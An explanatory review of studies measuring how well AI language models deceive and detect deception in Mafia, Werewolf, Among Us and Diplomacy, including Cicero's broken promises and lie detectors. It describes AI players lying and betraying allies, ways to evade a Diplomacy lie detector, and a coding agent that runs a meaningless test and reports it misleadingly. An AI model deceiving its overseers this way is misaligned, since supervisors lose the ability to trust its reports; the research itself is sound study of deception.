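Suppose Ann and Ben are the mafia. The day starts with two and a half minutes of open chat, and Carl remarks that Ann has been quiet and asks whom she suspects. Ann might respond by explaining her silence or saying that she suspects Dora. If Ben defends Ann, the others may connect the two of them later, so he might join Carl in accusing her. Then everyone votes in public. If most of them choose Dora, she leaves the game, and the others learn that she was innocent.

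At night, Ann and Ben have a minute to talk in private before they choose a bystander to kill. Killing Carl would remove Ann's accuser but give the survivors a clue. The next morning, Ann may have to explain why she voted against an innocent player and why Carl is dead.

The game ends when the group has voted out both mafia or when the mafia make up at least half of the survivors. If the group votes out an innocent player three days in a row, the mafia win.

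### One detector and two sets of transcripts

Kao and colleagues ran 35 games in which OpenAI's GPT-4o controlled all ten players. For comparison, they used 28 text-chat games that other researchers had run with people from an online marketplace for paid tasks. GPT-4-Turbo took no part in the live games. It only read the transcripts afterwards and named the two players it thought were mafia.

The detector also had less information than the players, because Kao and colleagues cut the announcements of each departing player's role, which would have given some answers away. Once the players learn that Dora was innocent, they can ask who pushed for her removal, but the detector had no confirmation of her role.

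The detector read each game up to the end of day one, then up to the end of day two, and so on. The table shows how often it named at least one mafia member, with the number of these snapshots in brackets.

| Transcript up to the end of | AI games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31.4% (35) | 46.4% (28) |
| Day 2 | 51.4% (35) | 57.1% (28) |
| Day 3 | 68.8% (32) | 73.9% (23) |
| Day 4 | 78.0% (9) | 62.5% (8) |
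| All snapshots | 52.3% (111) | 58.6% (87) |
| Random guessing | 37.8% | 40.3% |

It named both mafia in 8.1% of the AI snapshots and 12.6% of the human ones, compared with 2.2% and 2.6%, respectively, for guessing. Kao and colleagues take these results to suggest that language models deceive better than people in conversation, but the evidence is too weak to support that.

The 111 AI snapshots come from 35 games and are not independent, since a game's day-three transcript contains everything in its day-two transcript. Even if they were independent, the 6-point gap would have a margin of error of about 14 points. Part of the gap comes from the human games having slightly fewer players, which makes guessing easier. The detector beat guessing by 14.5 points in AI games and 18.3 in human games, a difference of 3.8 points.

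The gap also isn't consistent across days. On day one, the detector did worse on the AI games than random guessing would. By day four, it did better on the AI games than on the human ones, naming at least one mafia member in 7 of 9 AI games and 5 of 8 human games. There are too few day-four games to show a real reversal, but the abstract is wrong to claim that the result holds regardless of the day.

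The AI transcripts are also much longer, at roughly 30,000 words per game compared with about 430 for the human ones. The AI players sent more messages and wrote about 110 words in each, while the people wrote about 6. Kao and colleagues rejected the possibility that so much text had confused the detector, because its accuracy rose with each day it read. But later days also add votes and deaths, which could help the detector even if the long speeches confused it. A better check would be to shorten the AI speeches and run the detector again.

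A mafia member's success at hiding also depends on how the innocent players behave. In the AI games, every innocent player was a copy of the same model as the mafia, so all the players may have sounded alike. The detector would then struggle even if the mafia lied badly. The human players may not have been trying very hard to deceive anyone. They were paid strangers writing very short messages, and Kao and colleagues had already discarded 16 games because people failed to vote or had technical problems.

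No human judged either set, and newer models may read the games better than GPT-4-Turbo did. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several newer models on Avalon, a hidden-role game in which players go on missions that the evil minority can secretly sabotage. The models read 25 games and had to pick out the two evil players from four suspects. A random guess would be right one time in six. Claude Opus 5.5 was right in 18 games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 14 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 12.

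These scores are not comparable with GPT-4-Turbo's, because a sabotaged mission can provide proof of guilt. If a two-person mission fails, an honest player on it knows that the partner sabotaged it. Language models also wrote all the dialogue to match assigned tactics. Saad and colleagues trained a small model on such games and tested it on 20 games played by people. Its suspicions became more accurate with each round, but its final verdicts did not reliably improve.

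### People and AI players in the same game

Few studies put people and AI players in the same game, and those that do are small. Most measure whether people can spot the AI or which side wins, not whether people notice when the AI lies.

In *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) ran 21 games of Mafia by text chat with 64 people. Each game included one AI agent built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The agent repeatedly decided whether to speak, and before posting a message it waited as long as a person would take to type it. The players knew one of them was an AI but not which one.

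In a sample chat, the agent plays Mafia under the name Jackie. Within half a minute of the start, it says twice that it is still thinking, and another player points out that the game has just begun. The agent then has to decide whether to answer or keep quiet.

After the games, 59.6% of the human players correctly named the AI. With about seven other players to choose from, guessing would be right only about 15% of the time, so most people recognised the AI, perhaps partly because its messages were more than twice as long as theirs. Eckhaus and colleagues nevertheless present the result as a sign that people struggled to detect it. Recognising an AI player doesn't reveal whether it is mafia, and the AI still won about as often as the human players did, both as mafia and as a bystander.

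In *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model specifically for Werewolf and tested it against 14 people who had each played more than 1,000 games. In 20 of the test games, the AI controlled one whole team and people played the other. The AI's three werewolves beat the six human villagers in 7 of 10 games. When the sides switched, the AI's villagers beat the human werewolves in 5 of 10. Of all these results, the games with AI werewolves come closest to a test of human judges against AI deceivers. With only ten such games, however, the AI's true win rate as werewolves could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

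Ye and colleagues did not tell players beforehand that AIs would take part, but they required each player to judge whether every other participant was human or AI. Players identified the trained model as an AI 48.9% of the time and GPT-4o 76.6% of the time. Being asked would have alerted players to look for AIs in later games. We would also need to know how often players mistook humans for AIs to tell whether they were merely guessing about the trained model.

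In He, Huang and colleagues' *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026), one person played Werewolf with seven AI players. When that person was a werewolf, trying to fool the AI players, the werewolf team won 8 out of 10 games. In comparable games with only AI players, the werewolves won 9 out of 20, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

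Two other projects put one volunteer in a five-player game with four AI agents. *MultiMind* (2025) had 8 volunteers who played ten games each, and *CaM-Wolf* (2026) had 16 who played five each. In both, the new agent received the fewest votes from the volunteers on average. That average includes games in which the agent was a villager and had no need to lie, so the result may not mean that it lied well as a werewolf.

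*Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) offers a rough comparison between live judges and readers. Middle-school pupils played a live game in which they tried to tell human players from AI ones, and three language models later read the records. The models did better than chance but much worse than the pupils, and their performance often levelled off or fell as the conversation grew longer. This is another reason to suspect that the length of the AI transcripts may have done harm in Kao and colleagues' experiment. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of taking part, because the live judges were children and the readers were language models.

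### Elo ratings in Among Us

Because games with people are slow and expensive, most researchers have AI models play each other and rank the models by the results. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) did this with a text version of the video game *Among Us*. Five crewmates complete tasks while two impostors try to kill them without anyone noticing. When someone reports a body or calls an emergency meeting, the players discuss what they have seen and vote on whom to remove. The crewmates win by finishing all their tasks or removing both impostors. The impostors win by outnumbering the crewmates or surviving until the time limit.

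Each model received two Elo ratings, a method borrowed from chess. Its deception rating came from games as an impostor and its detection rating from games as a crewmate. All ratings started at 1500. Before each game, the ratings give the impostor's expected score, which is its estimated chance of winning:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((C − I) / 400))

Here I is the impostor's rating and C is the average rating of the crewmates. An impostor rated 1600 against crewmates who average 1500 has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 0.64. After the game, its rating changes by

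32 × (actual score − expected score)

where the actual score is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A win would raise this impostor's rating by about 11.5 points to 1611.5, and a loss would lower it by about 20.5 points to 1579.5. It loses more than it gains because the ratings had predicted that it would win.

The formula uses only the difference between the two ratings. If every model's rating rose by 500 points, the predictions would stay the same. If the crewmates were worse at spotting lies but still started at 1500, the same impostor would win more often and its rating would climb, even though it was lying no better. A deception rating of 1700 therefore only has meaning relative to the group of models that produced it. It can't predict how often the model would fool a person, because no people were in that group.

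Golechha and Garriga-Alonso rated 18 models over 2,054 games. Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had much higher deception ratings than the others, but about the same detection ratings as smaller and simpler models. They conclude that progress in AI was improving deception more than detection. The models they tested date from April 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may not follow the same pattern.

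Both ratings also depend on teammates. An impostor can win because its partner lied well, and a crewmate can win because the others finished their tasks quickly. Mixing the teams at random evens out this luck over many games, but a crewmate's rating still reflects skill at tasks as well as skill at detecting lies.

### Which statements are lies?

Impostors tell the truth much of the time, so knowing a player's role isn't enough to tell which of their statements are deceptive. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found that impostors sometimes stayed truthful to gain trust. They also distinguish lying from deception, since an impostor can deceive the others without lying by steering the discussion towards something true but irrelevant.

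In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) tried to label deception in individual statements. Earlier experiments, including The Traitors, a simulation that gave players persistent memory, had no such labels. In *WOLF*'s Werewolf games, all played by language models, each speaker privately recorded whether its own statement was deceptive and, if so, whether it had left something out, distorted a fact, changed the subject or made something up. The other players recorded whether they thought the statement was deceptive and how suspicious they were of the speaker.

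This could show exactly which lies people or models miss, but the published numbers are hard to trust. The abstract reports 7,320 statements, with the werewolves deceiving in 31% of their turns. The results section analyses 324 statements and reports that speakers labelled 69.4% of all statements deceptive. The labels themselves barely separate honest roles from dishonest ones:

| Role | Statements | Labelled deceptive by the speaker | Average suspicion from others |
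|---|---|---|---|
| Villager | 150 | 71% | 47.9% |
| Werewolf | 74 | 76% | 53.3% |
| Seer (can check one player's role each night) | 61 | 74% | 55.1% |
| Doctor (can protect one player each night) | 39 | 69% | 60.8% |

Villagers have almost no reason to lie, yet they labeled their own statements deceptive nearly as often as werewolves labeled theirs. Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers counted hedging and cautious omissions as deception. If so, the label covers much more than a supervisor would call deception.

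They also report that players were right about 72% of the time when they flagged a statement as deceptive. This is only slightly better than chance. If 69.4% of statements are labeled deceptive, a player who flagged statements at random would be right 69.4% of the time.

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, looked for verbal cues in 5,404 public statements from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf among 12 language models. Seers and other special roles talk about their powers, which makes them sound different from everyone else whether or not they are lying, so the main comparison included only ordinary werewolves and ordinary villagers.

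Werewolves used more words that express certainty and also more that express uncertainty, so neither confidence nor hesitation alone identified them. Both differences are tiny. For certainty, the gap is about one extra word in every 1,350, which no human player could notice in speeches that the platform cut off at 240 characters.

Emotional language at first seemed to be a stronger cue, but the difference came almost entirely from one word, *tai* ("too"), and disappeared when Cui and colleagues removed that word from their list. A werewolf who calls two matching reports "too much of a coincidence" may be making an argument without showing emotion.

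Three human raters who didn't know the speakers' roles found more useful differences when they scored 392 statements from 0 to 3 on several kinds of behaviour. They scored werewolves 0.42 points higher for defending themselves at excessive length and 0.32 points higher for presenting themselves as trustworthy. Five language models that judged single statements identified the speaker's side 60.8% to 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

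Cui and colleagues did not check whether any of the statements were true, so these are signs of being a werewolf and not necessarily of lying. Signs of a player's role can easily be mistaken for signs of lying. In one of their tests, a text classifier separated the whole werewolf side from ordinary villagers with 88.1% accuracy. It also separated honest players with special roles from ordinary villagers with 89.8% accuracy, although these two groups were on the same side.

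Golechha and Garriga-Alonso face a similar problem with their lie detectors, which read a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing text). The detectors were extremely good at recognising deceptive outputs in Among Us, but almost all the deception came from impostors, so a detector could score well just by recognising that the model had been given the impostor role.

### Whom the group accuses

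Groups often vote people out for reasons unrelated to lying. In Eckhaus and colleagues' games, the most talkative player was especially likely to be voted out. A deceiver can learn from this to say less, which lowers its chance of being voted out without making its lies more convincing.

He and colleagues found a similar pattern among AI players. They first used a questionnaire to measure whether each model tended to persuade others or go along with them. In two role assignments where the werewolves were models that tended to go along, the werewolves won 9 games out of 20. In two other assignments, where the werewolves were more persuasive models, they won 2 out of 20. The quieter werewolves may have attracted less attention. However, changing the werewolves also changed which models played the seer and the other roles, so the werewolves' manner may not fully explain the difference.

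Honest players can look guilty because they have something legitimate to hide. In the table above, the seer and the doctor drew more suspicion than the werewolves. If the seer announces her role on the first day, the werewolves are likely to target her that night, so she may stay vague until she has found a werewolf. Suspicion of the seer fell from 57.2% to 48.5% once she revealed what she knew. The evidence on the doctor is less clear, because another part of the same paper reports suspicion of only 44–46%.

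False accusations can also mislead someone who reads the game later. In one of Kao and colleagues' AI games, the detector identified Ronny, an innocent player, as mafia, partly because other players had repeatedly voted against him. It also treated his attempts to defend himself as typical of the mafia. Readers of a live game might do better if they first saw the conversation without the votes.

Agarwal and colleagues updated each player's suspicion of another after every statement by adding 70% of the latest judgment to 30% of the old value. If suspicion is 0.2 and the next statement seems very dishonest, at 0.9, suspicion rises to 0.69. One reassuring statement rated 0.2 then lowers it to 0.35. Under this rule, a liar who slips can recover quickly by saying something harmless, though people may stay suspicious for longer than the formula allows. Average suspicion of the werewolves still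 rose from about 52% in the early rounds to 62% by the end, while suspicion of the villagers stayed flat.

### Lies told through actions

A player in the original Among Us can mislead others without saying anything, for example by standing at a task and pretending to work on it. Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, built a version in Minecraft to study this. Eight AI agents, two of them impostors, move around a three-dimensional world and receive images of their surroundings. They can speak only during meetings.

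Two of the researchers studied 48 games and identified 23 kinds of deceptive act. Eleven involve no speech. An impostor may fake a task, follow a victim, wait until nobody is watching before it kills, run away afterwards or walk past a body without reporting it. It may also report its own victim to look innocent. The spoken acts include inventing an alibi, accusing the accuser and claiming to have seen something that never happened. A language model then labelled the acts in further games and agreed with human labellers nearly as well as the humans agreed with each other.

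A transcript of the meetings in Among Us would include what the players said but not what they did. If an impostor claims that it was repairing the wiring, a reader can't tell whether another player saw it there, or whether it was only pretending to work. Similarly, a coding agent could run a long test that checks nothing important and then truthfully report that it ran a test.

In 192 games, impostor wins correlated most strongly with two acts that involved no speech: killing when no witness was near (+0.43) and fleeing afterwards (+0.41). No spoken act had a correlation above +0.21. The first two correlations partly follow from the rules, because impostors win by killing crewmates. An impostor that kills more often also has more chances to flee from a body, so both rise even if nobody is deceived.

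Faking tasks is a clearer example of deception, but the evidence on whether it works is mixed. When Ahn and colleagues compared six models, the three most successful impostors faked tasks 6.6 times as often as the three least successful. But across the 192 games, which used only two models, faking tasks had almost no relationship with winning (−0.07). Six models are too few to settle the question. Ahn and colleagues also warn that some of these acts may reflect skilful play more than deception, and that they don't know how well the results apply outside the game.

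The labelling also used information that real judges lack. Before an impostor moved or killed, it wrote a note, hidden from the other players, stating its intention. These notes made it easier to tell a faked task from a clumsy attempt at a real one. A supervisor who saw only the agent's actions would often be unsure which it was.

### Why winning is a poor measure of lying

It seems natural to measure deception by how often the deceivers win, but the rules alone can produce a high win rate. In the ten-player version of Mafia, suppose that every vote falls on a random player, so that lying and detecting lies make no difference. Let W(n, m) be the mafia's chance of winning when a day begins with n players, m of them mafia. Each day and night together remove two players, so

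W(n, m) = (m/n) × W(n − 2, m − 1) + (1 − m/n) × W(n − 2, m)

W, the mafia's chance of winning without fooling anybody, is 0 when no mafia remain and 1 when they make up at least half of the players. In a game that starts with ten players, two of them mafia, W(10, 2) is 0.78.

In Agarwal and colleagues' 100 games, the werewolves won 70, the villagers won 10 and 20 had no winner. Their rules differ, so the 78% benchmark doesn't apply, but the 70 wins can't be taken as evidence of skilful lying until someone works out how many games the werewolves would win if votes were random. The same applies to the seven games that Ye and colleagues' AI werewolves won against human experts.

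A team's result is also a poor measure of how well any one player played. Ye and colleagues did not train their model on wins and losses alone, because a player can make poor decisions and still win. They rewarded particular moves, such as a villager's vote against a werewolf, and treated a speech as bad if the group then voted the speaker out. These signals are more precise, but since groups tend to vote out talkative players, the speech signal may partly teach a model to keep quiet.

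In Among Us, the crewmates can win without catching anyone. They won 105 of Ahn and colleagues' 192 games, 98 by finishing their tasks and only 7 by voting out the impostors. Moving around efficiently helps crewmates finish tasks, and it helps impostors too. This may explain why Ahn and colleagues, unlike Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, found that models that did well as impostors also tended to do well as crewmates (a correlation of +0.71 across 12 models). Impostors can also win without deceiving anyone. In a ten-game trial, Ahn and colleagues limited the impostors to what they could see from their own position. The impostors killed nobody but won one game because time ran out.

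Changing the crewmates can also change the impostors' win rate substantially. When GPT-4.1 mini played every part, the impostors won 60% of 48 games against crewmates with one method of remembering and planning, and 25% of 48 games against crewmates with another. Neither crew won any of those 96 games by voting the impostors out, so the difference doesn't show that the second crew was better at spotting lies.

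## Lies and betrayal in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game about Europe on the eve of the First World War. Seven players each run a country, and to win alone, a player must capture 18 of the 34 cities called supply centres. Unlike players of Mafia and Among Us, who have to find out who is working against them, Diplomacy players know from the start that everyone is a rival. Nobody has a secret role, and all the pieces are in view. But the countries start out fairly evenly matched, so rivals have to help one another for a while, and each must judge when an ally is about to betray them.

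Every turn, the players negotiate, mostly in private pairs, then submit written orders that all take effect at once. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that nothing they say in private binds their moves. The game has no dice, and the larger force wins any battle. A player can use a unit to support someone else's attack, so persuading a neighbour to help is almost as good as having another army.

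*Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from an online game in which Germany and Austria have been good allies for most of the game. Germany suggests that Austria send its armies east with German support and dismantle Turkey the following year. Germany would deal with England and France, and Austria could take Italy. Austria answers, "Sounds like a perfect plan! Happy to follow through," but invades Germany when the orders take effect.

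The lie works because Germany has to commit its armies before it can see whether Austria has kept its word. A suspicious Germany could have kept some units at home or attacked first, but if Austria had been sincere, that would have wasted a useful alliance.

Austria also takes a risk, because Germany still has armies that Austria may need against Italy or Turkey a few turns later. A werewolf, by contrast, has no further use for a villager it has killed. Liars in Diplomacy therefore have some reason to protect their reputation, though reconciliation was rare in these games. Two players who had been allies for two seasons (half-years of game time) had a 35% chance of falling out, while two who had been at war for as long had only a 7% chance of making peace.

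### Labels made during play

When Austria praised Germany's plan before invading, nobody recorded whether it was already planning the invasion. *It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) recorded this kind of information during play. Senders marked each message as honest or not, and receivers marked whether they believed it. Over 12 games, the players exchanged 17,289 messages, and senders marked 842 of them (4.9%) as lies, far below the 50% rate in most laboratory studies.

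In one of these lies, Russia told Turkey that it would move a unit from Ukraine to Galicia and asked for support there, and Turkey agreed. *PU-Lie* (2025) reprints another, in which Italy asked, "We're friends, right?" and claimed that every message it had sent during the game was true.

A researcher can compare the messages with the later orders to see whether Russia moved to Galicia. If it didn't, it may have been lying, or it may have meant its promise and then received a better offer from another player. Russia's own label distinguishes these cases. The orders also can't show whether Turkey believed the promise, because Turkey might doubt it and still help if refusing seemed riskier.

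Many lies can't be checked against the orders. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, sorted the 842 lies by keyword and found that only 286, about a third, concerned moves such as attacks or retreats. The rest included false excuses and professions of loyalty like Italy's. Keywords are a crude way to sort messages, but someone who looked only for broken promises would probably miss most of the lies.

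The labels can miss deception, because a player who misleads an ally using only true statements may mark every one as honest. Asking receivers to judge each message could also make them more suspicious.

Peskov and colleagues also trained models to find the lies. A model that used the earlier conversation and the balance of power between the two players did nearly as well as the human receivers. This was not a high standard. When Wongkamjan and colleagues later tested the same model on a sample of the messages, it caught only 17% of the lies. The receivers could ask questions and knew their own plans, yet they did only slightly better than a model that used only the record. But we can't tell how much taking part helped them without a comparison to people who only read the same messages.

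### Warning signs before a betrayal

Moves on the board reveal a betrayal even without labeled messages. Niculae and colleagues looked for warning signs of betrayal in 249 online games with about 145,000 messages. They counted two players as friends if the players had supported each other's units over at least three seasons. A friendship ended in betrayal if at least two hostile acts followed, and whoever attacked first was the betrayer. For comparison, they matched each betrayal with a lasting friendship of similar length at a similar stage of the game.

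Before the betrayal, betrayers wrote more positive messages than players whose friendships lasted. Victims talked more about future plans than their betrayers did. As the attack approached, betrayers became even more positive but less polite.

These signs are weak. A classifier that used them distinguished friendships that ended in betrayal from lasting ones with 57% accuracy, compared with 52% for always guessing "lasting". Predicting when the betrayal would happen was also hard. The classifier's F-score for identifying the last season before the break was 0.31, compared with about 0.25 for raising the alarm every season. The F-score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of real cases found.

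The paper's claim that the classifier beat the human players rests on the victims' failure to see the betrayal coming, but that failure follows from how the researchers chose the cases. Every victim in the data was still helping the betrayer until shortly before the attack. A player who sensed the danger and struck first would appear in the data as the betrayer. The study shows that the messages contained some evidence of the coming betrayal, but it can't show how often people notice such evidence.

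### Cicero and the dispute over its honesty

In 2022, Meta built Cicero, the first AI system to play the full game, including the negotiations, at the level of strong human players. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues described it in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. Cicero played 40 games in an online league, scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. The other players had not been told that one of their opponents was a machine.

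Cicero had a planning program that chose its moves and a small language model that wrote messages to fit them. When Cicero offered to support an attack, the offer was supposed to match what it planned to do at that moment. Meta's researchers therefore described it as largely honest.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) disagreed in *AI Deception*, a survey of deceptive behaviour by AI systems. In one of their examples, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then told England it would defend England against any invasion there, and afterwards told Germany they were ready to attack.

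The two sides are partly arguing about different things. If Cicero promises a move, then changes its plan and doesn't tell its ally, it has broken a promise without lying when it made it. That defence is weak in the North Sea case, because Cicero had agreed on the attack before it offered England protection. In either case, England would have been wrong to rely on Cicero. Researchers would have to compare each promise with the plan Cicero held when it wrote the message to find out how often it lied.

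### Recognising the bot and recognising the lie

A person playing against an AI faces three separate problems: recognising that it is an AI, noticing when it lies, and avoiding the loss the lie was meant to cause. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports on 24 games that measured the first two and recorded who won. Experienced human players filled 69 of the 168 seats, and Cicero filled the other 99. The human players knew at least one opponent was a bot. They guessed which opponents were human, labelled the messages they sent and received, and entered their planned moves before each round of talks.

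Players' average F-score for identifying the bots rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people can reliably recognise Cicero. But Cicero played about two-thirds of the opponents, so if the F-score measures success at finding Cicero, a player who called every opponent a bot would score about 0.8. The rise could therefore mean that players learned to tell Cicero from humans, or only that they became more willing to answer "bot".

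Recognising lies was much harder, as the labels show:

| Messages | Number | Sender marked as a lie | Receiver thought it was a lie | Software detected a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 45 (2.0%) | 162 (7.1%) | 35 (1.5%) |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 273 (5.3%) | – | 63 (1.2%) |
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | – | 1,005 (14.4%) | 53 (0.8%) |

Receivers caught five of the 45 lies that people told each other and wrongly doubted 157 honest messages. If they had flagged the same number of messages at random, they would have caught about three lies, so there is no clear sign that they could detect lies.

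People lied to Cicero more than twice as often as they lied to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that this was because players expected Cicero not to hold a grudge. Their reported figures, 3.7% for lies to Cicero and 0.6% for lies to other people, make the difference look larger because both are percentages of all the messages that people sent.

The players were also twice as suspicious of Cicero's messages as of other people's. They may have trusted a message less once they thought a bot had written it. Nobody labelled Cicero's messages as honest or deceptive when it sent them, so we can't tell how many of the 1,005 accusations were right.

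The software's results suggest that Cicero broke its promises less often than people did, but this is weak evidence. The software compared the moves that players promised with the moves they ordered, and in a check, only about half of the breaches it reported were real. It also missed promises that didn't mention a specific move. In one game, a human playing Italy deceived Cicero by agreeing to a general alliance, which the software couldn't check.

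### Losing without being fooled

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. This is a strong result, even though it had more than half of the seats and would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. Communication seems to have contributed little to this success. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran another 180 games in which only copies of Cicero played, and only some copies could send messages. The most useful form of communication gained a player about 0.2 supply centres, which could easily be chance, while playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

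Talk might matter more against people than against copies of Cicero, but Cicero was not very persuasive with people either. People adopted 10.9% of the moves Cicero suggested that they hadn't already planned, compared with 21.1% of such moves suggested by other people.

Meta's other Diplomacy system, Diplodocus, played a version without messages. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), an expert player named Zijlstra recalls a game in which Diplodocus moved into one of his home cities early. Experienced players usually consider this an act of war and avoid it, but Diplodocus finished in a very strong position. A person who spotted every bot and every lie could still lose to an opponent that chose better moves.

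In a case from Wongkamjan and colleagues' 2025 paper, France believed Italy's false promise to move its army from Tyrolia to Munich, and lost Burgundy and then Marseilles to Germany. Had France seen through the lie, it could have defended Burgundy and kept an army that it had to disband.

But France could also have avoided the loss without detecting the lie, by guarding Burgundy whatever Italy said. And detecting the lie would not have helped if France had no unit to spare. Similarly, the coding agent's supervisor can limit the damage from a false report by rerunning the tests herself every time, even if she never learns to tell which reports are false.

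None of these studies measured how many losses people avoided by spotting lies. The 2024 games came close, because players recorded their plans before the talks. Researchers could use those plans to count how often a lie changed a player's orders, and then estimate how much the player lost as a result.

### Offers that are too good to be true

Wongkamjan and colleagues built part of such an estimate into a lie detector in 2025. Software first turns a message into a proposed set of moves. The part of Cicero that evaluates positions then estimates how well each player would do if the other kept or broke the deal. Suppose Austria proposes a plan to Germany. Let G(x, y) be Germany's expected result when Germany does x and Austria does y, and let A(x, y) be Austria's. The detector calculates

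bait = G(follow, keep) − G(own plan, keep)

switch = G(follow, keep) − G(follow, break)

edge = A(follow, break) − A(own plan, break)

The bait is what Germany gains by following the proposal if Austria is honest. The switch is what Germany loses if it follows the proposal and Austria breaks its word. The edge is what Austria gains by getting Germany to follow the proposal and then breaking its own word. A classifier combines these three numbers with the wording of the message.

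In a test on 1,000 of Peskov and colleagues' messages, 80 of them lies, the detector caught 19 of the lies and wrongly flagged one honest message. Llama 3.1 8B, which was given the board state and Cicero's predicted moves, caught 44 lies but wrongly flagged 412 honest messages, so many that a player would soon start to ignore its warnings.

Wongkamjan and colleagues aimed to catch as many lies as possible, but their detector catches few, though it is rarely wrong when it flags one. On a larger collection of Meta's games, human reviewers agreed with 73% of its warnings. The reviewers checked whether the sender's orders matched the promise, so in some of those cases the sender may have changed their mind rather than lied.

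Of the 61 lies the detector missed, 41 contained no move the software could extract. A liar who knew how the detector worked could keep promises vague, as Italy did with its general alliance, or lie only about friendship. The tests used finished games, so nobody could adapt in this way. They also can't show whether a warning would lead a player to defend the right city, or whether players would trust unflagged messages too much.

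### General-purpose models at the table

Cicero needed special training on human games, but Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, got ordinary language models to play the full game by describing the board to them in text. Every player was an AI, so the results don't show whether people would have been fooled. The models also date from mid-2025 or earlier.

Duffy and colleagues tracked the promises of four models over eight games each. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out the promises, and another checked them against the next set of orders. On average, the models broke between 35% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51% (Kimi K2) of their promises. These rates are not comparable with Cicero's 0.8%, because that figure is a share of all Cicero's messages, and most of them contained no promise.

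The models broke 60–78% of their promises to support another unit or join an attack, but only 10–30% of their promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues suggest that models make promises they can easily keep and break those that would limit them most. Mistakes could also explain some of the difference. Staying neutral may require no action, whereas support orders are complicated and the models often got them wrong. A model that tried to help but wrote an invalid order would appear to have broken its promise on purpose. Each model kept a private diary of its strategy, which might help researchers tell mistakes from planned betrayals.

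Promises may also restrain the player who makes them. OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with its rivals even as its army grew. It scored about the same as Kimi K2 in games with negotiation but clearly better in games without it. Duffy and colleagues think friendly relations may have made o3 reluctant to take its allies' territory.

In a separate experiment, Turkey faced six hostile neighbours, all played by Mistral Small, and was told to improve relations using a particular method. Lying worked in 11% of attempts, much more often than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy, but sincere apologies also worked well. An attempt counted as a success if the neighbour stopped listing Turkey as an enemy after one round of talks. That neighbour might still call Turkey "unfriendly" and could still invade on the next turn.

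## Repeated advice and reputation

Austria's lie to Germany worked partly because the two had been good allies for most of the game. Deceivers outside board games have also built trust before using it. During the Second World War, the Germans took control of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, and kept up its radio transmissions to Moscow. At first they included some accurate and important information, presumably so that Moscow would still trust the network when a false message mattered most.

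In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2020) tell this story and one about a waiter called Vincent. At large dinners, he would advise the first customer against her choice of starter and suggest a cheaper one. Once he had won the table's trust, he would recommend the most expensive wine. Anyone who judged Vincent by his advice on starters would have thought he was on the customers' side.

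### Friend or enemy

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a receiver who must decide whether to trust an adviser with unknown motives. The adviser may be a friend, who wants the receiver to decide well, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. Claiming to be a friend proves nothing, so advisers become credible only by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. This gives an enemy a reason to be accurate too, until a decision is important enough that misleading the receiver is worth losing the reputation. The value of a good reputation can also sustain long-term arrangements without binding contracts.

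According to Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), advisers in models of this kind typically build trust early and then destroy it by exploiting it. In their own model, a spy leaves secret information unused for a while so that the target, thinking the spy knows nothing, acts more openly.

Ettinger and Jehiel turned Sobel's idea into a game that people could play in a laboratory. It lasts 20 periods. In each one, the sender learns whether a hidden number is 0 or 1 and tells the receiver, truthfully or not. The receiver chooses any value a between 0 and 1, and then learns the true number s. The pay-offs for the period are

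receiver: w × (1 − (a − s)²)

hostile sender: w × (a − s)²

where w is 5 in the fifth period and 1 in all the others. A friendly sender always tells the truth. The receiver does best by moving away from the message by exactly the probability that it is false. If the message is 1 and she thinks there is a 10% chance that it is a lie, she should choose 0.9.

Suppose 80% of senders are enemies, and the receiver believes that enemies lie half the time in every period. She therefore gives the first message a 40% chance of being false. An enemy who lies immediately earns (1 − 0.4)², or 0.36. Friends never lie, so the receiver now knows she is facing an enemy and chooses 0.5 from then on, whatever the message. The enemy earns 0.25 in each of the next three periods and 1.25 in the fifth, for a total of 2.36.

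An enemy who tells the truth four times earns only about 0.36 from those four periods combined. But by the fifth, the receiver thinks a lie is 10% likely, so a lie earns 5 × 0.9², or 4.05. The total is 4.41, almost twice as much. The last 15 periods are worth the same either way, because the receiver has caught the enemy by then.

The plan fails if the receiver expects it. If she knew that every enemy would wait, she would completely believe the first four messages and treat the fifth as 80% likely to be false, so the enemy would get a total of 0.2. At equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing strategy, most enemies therefore lie earlier and only about 14% wait for the fifth period.

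### What an honest record is worth

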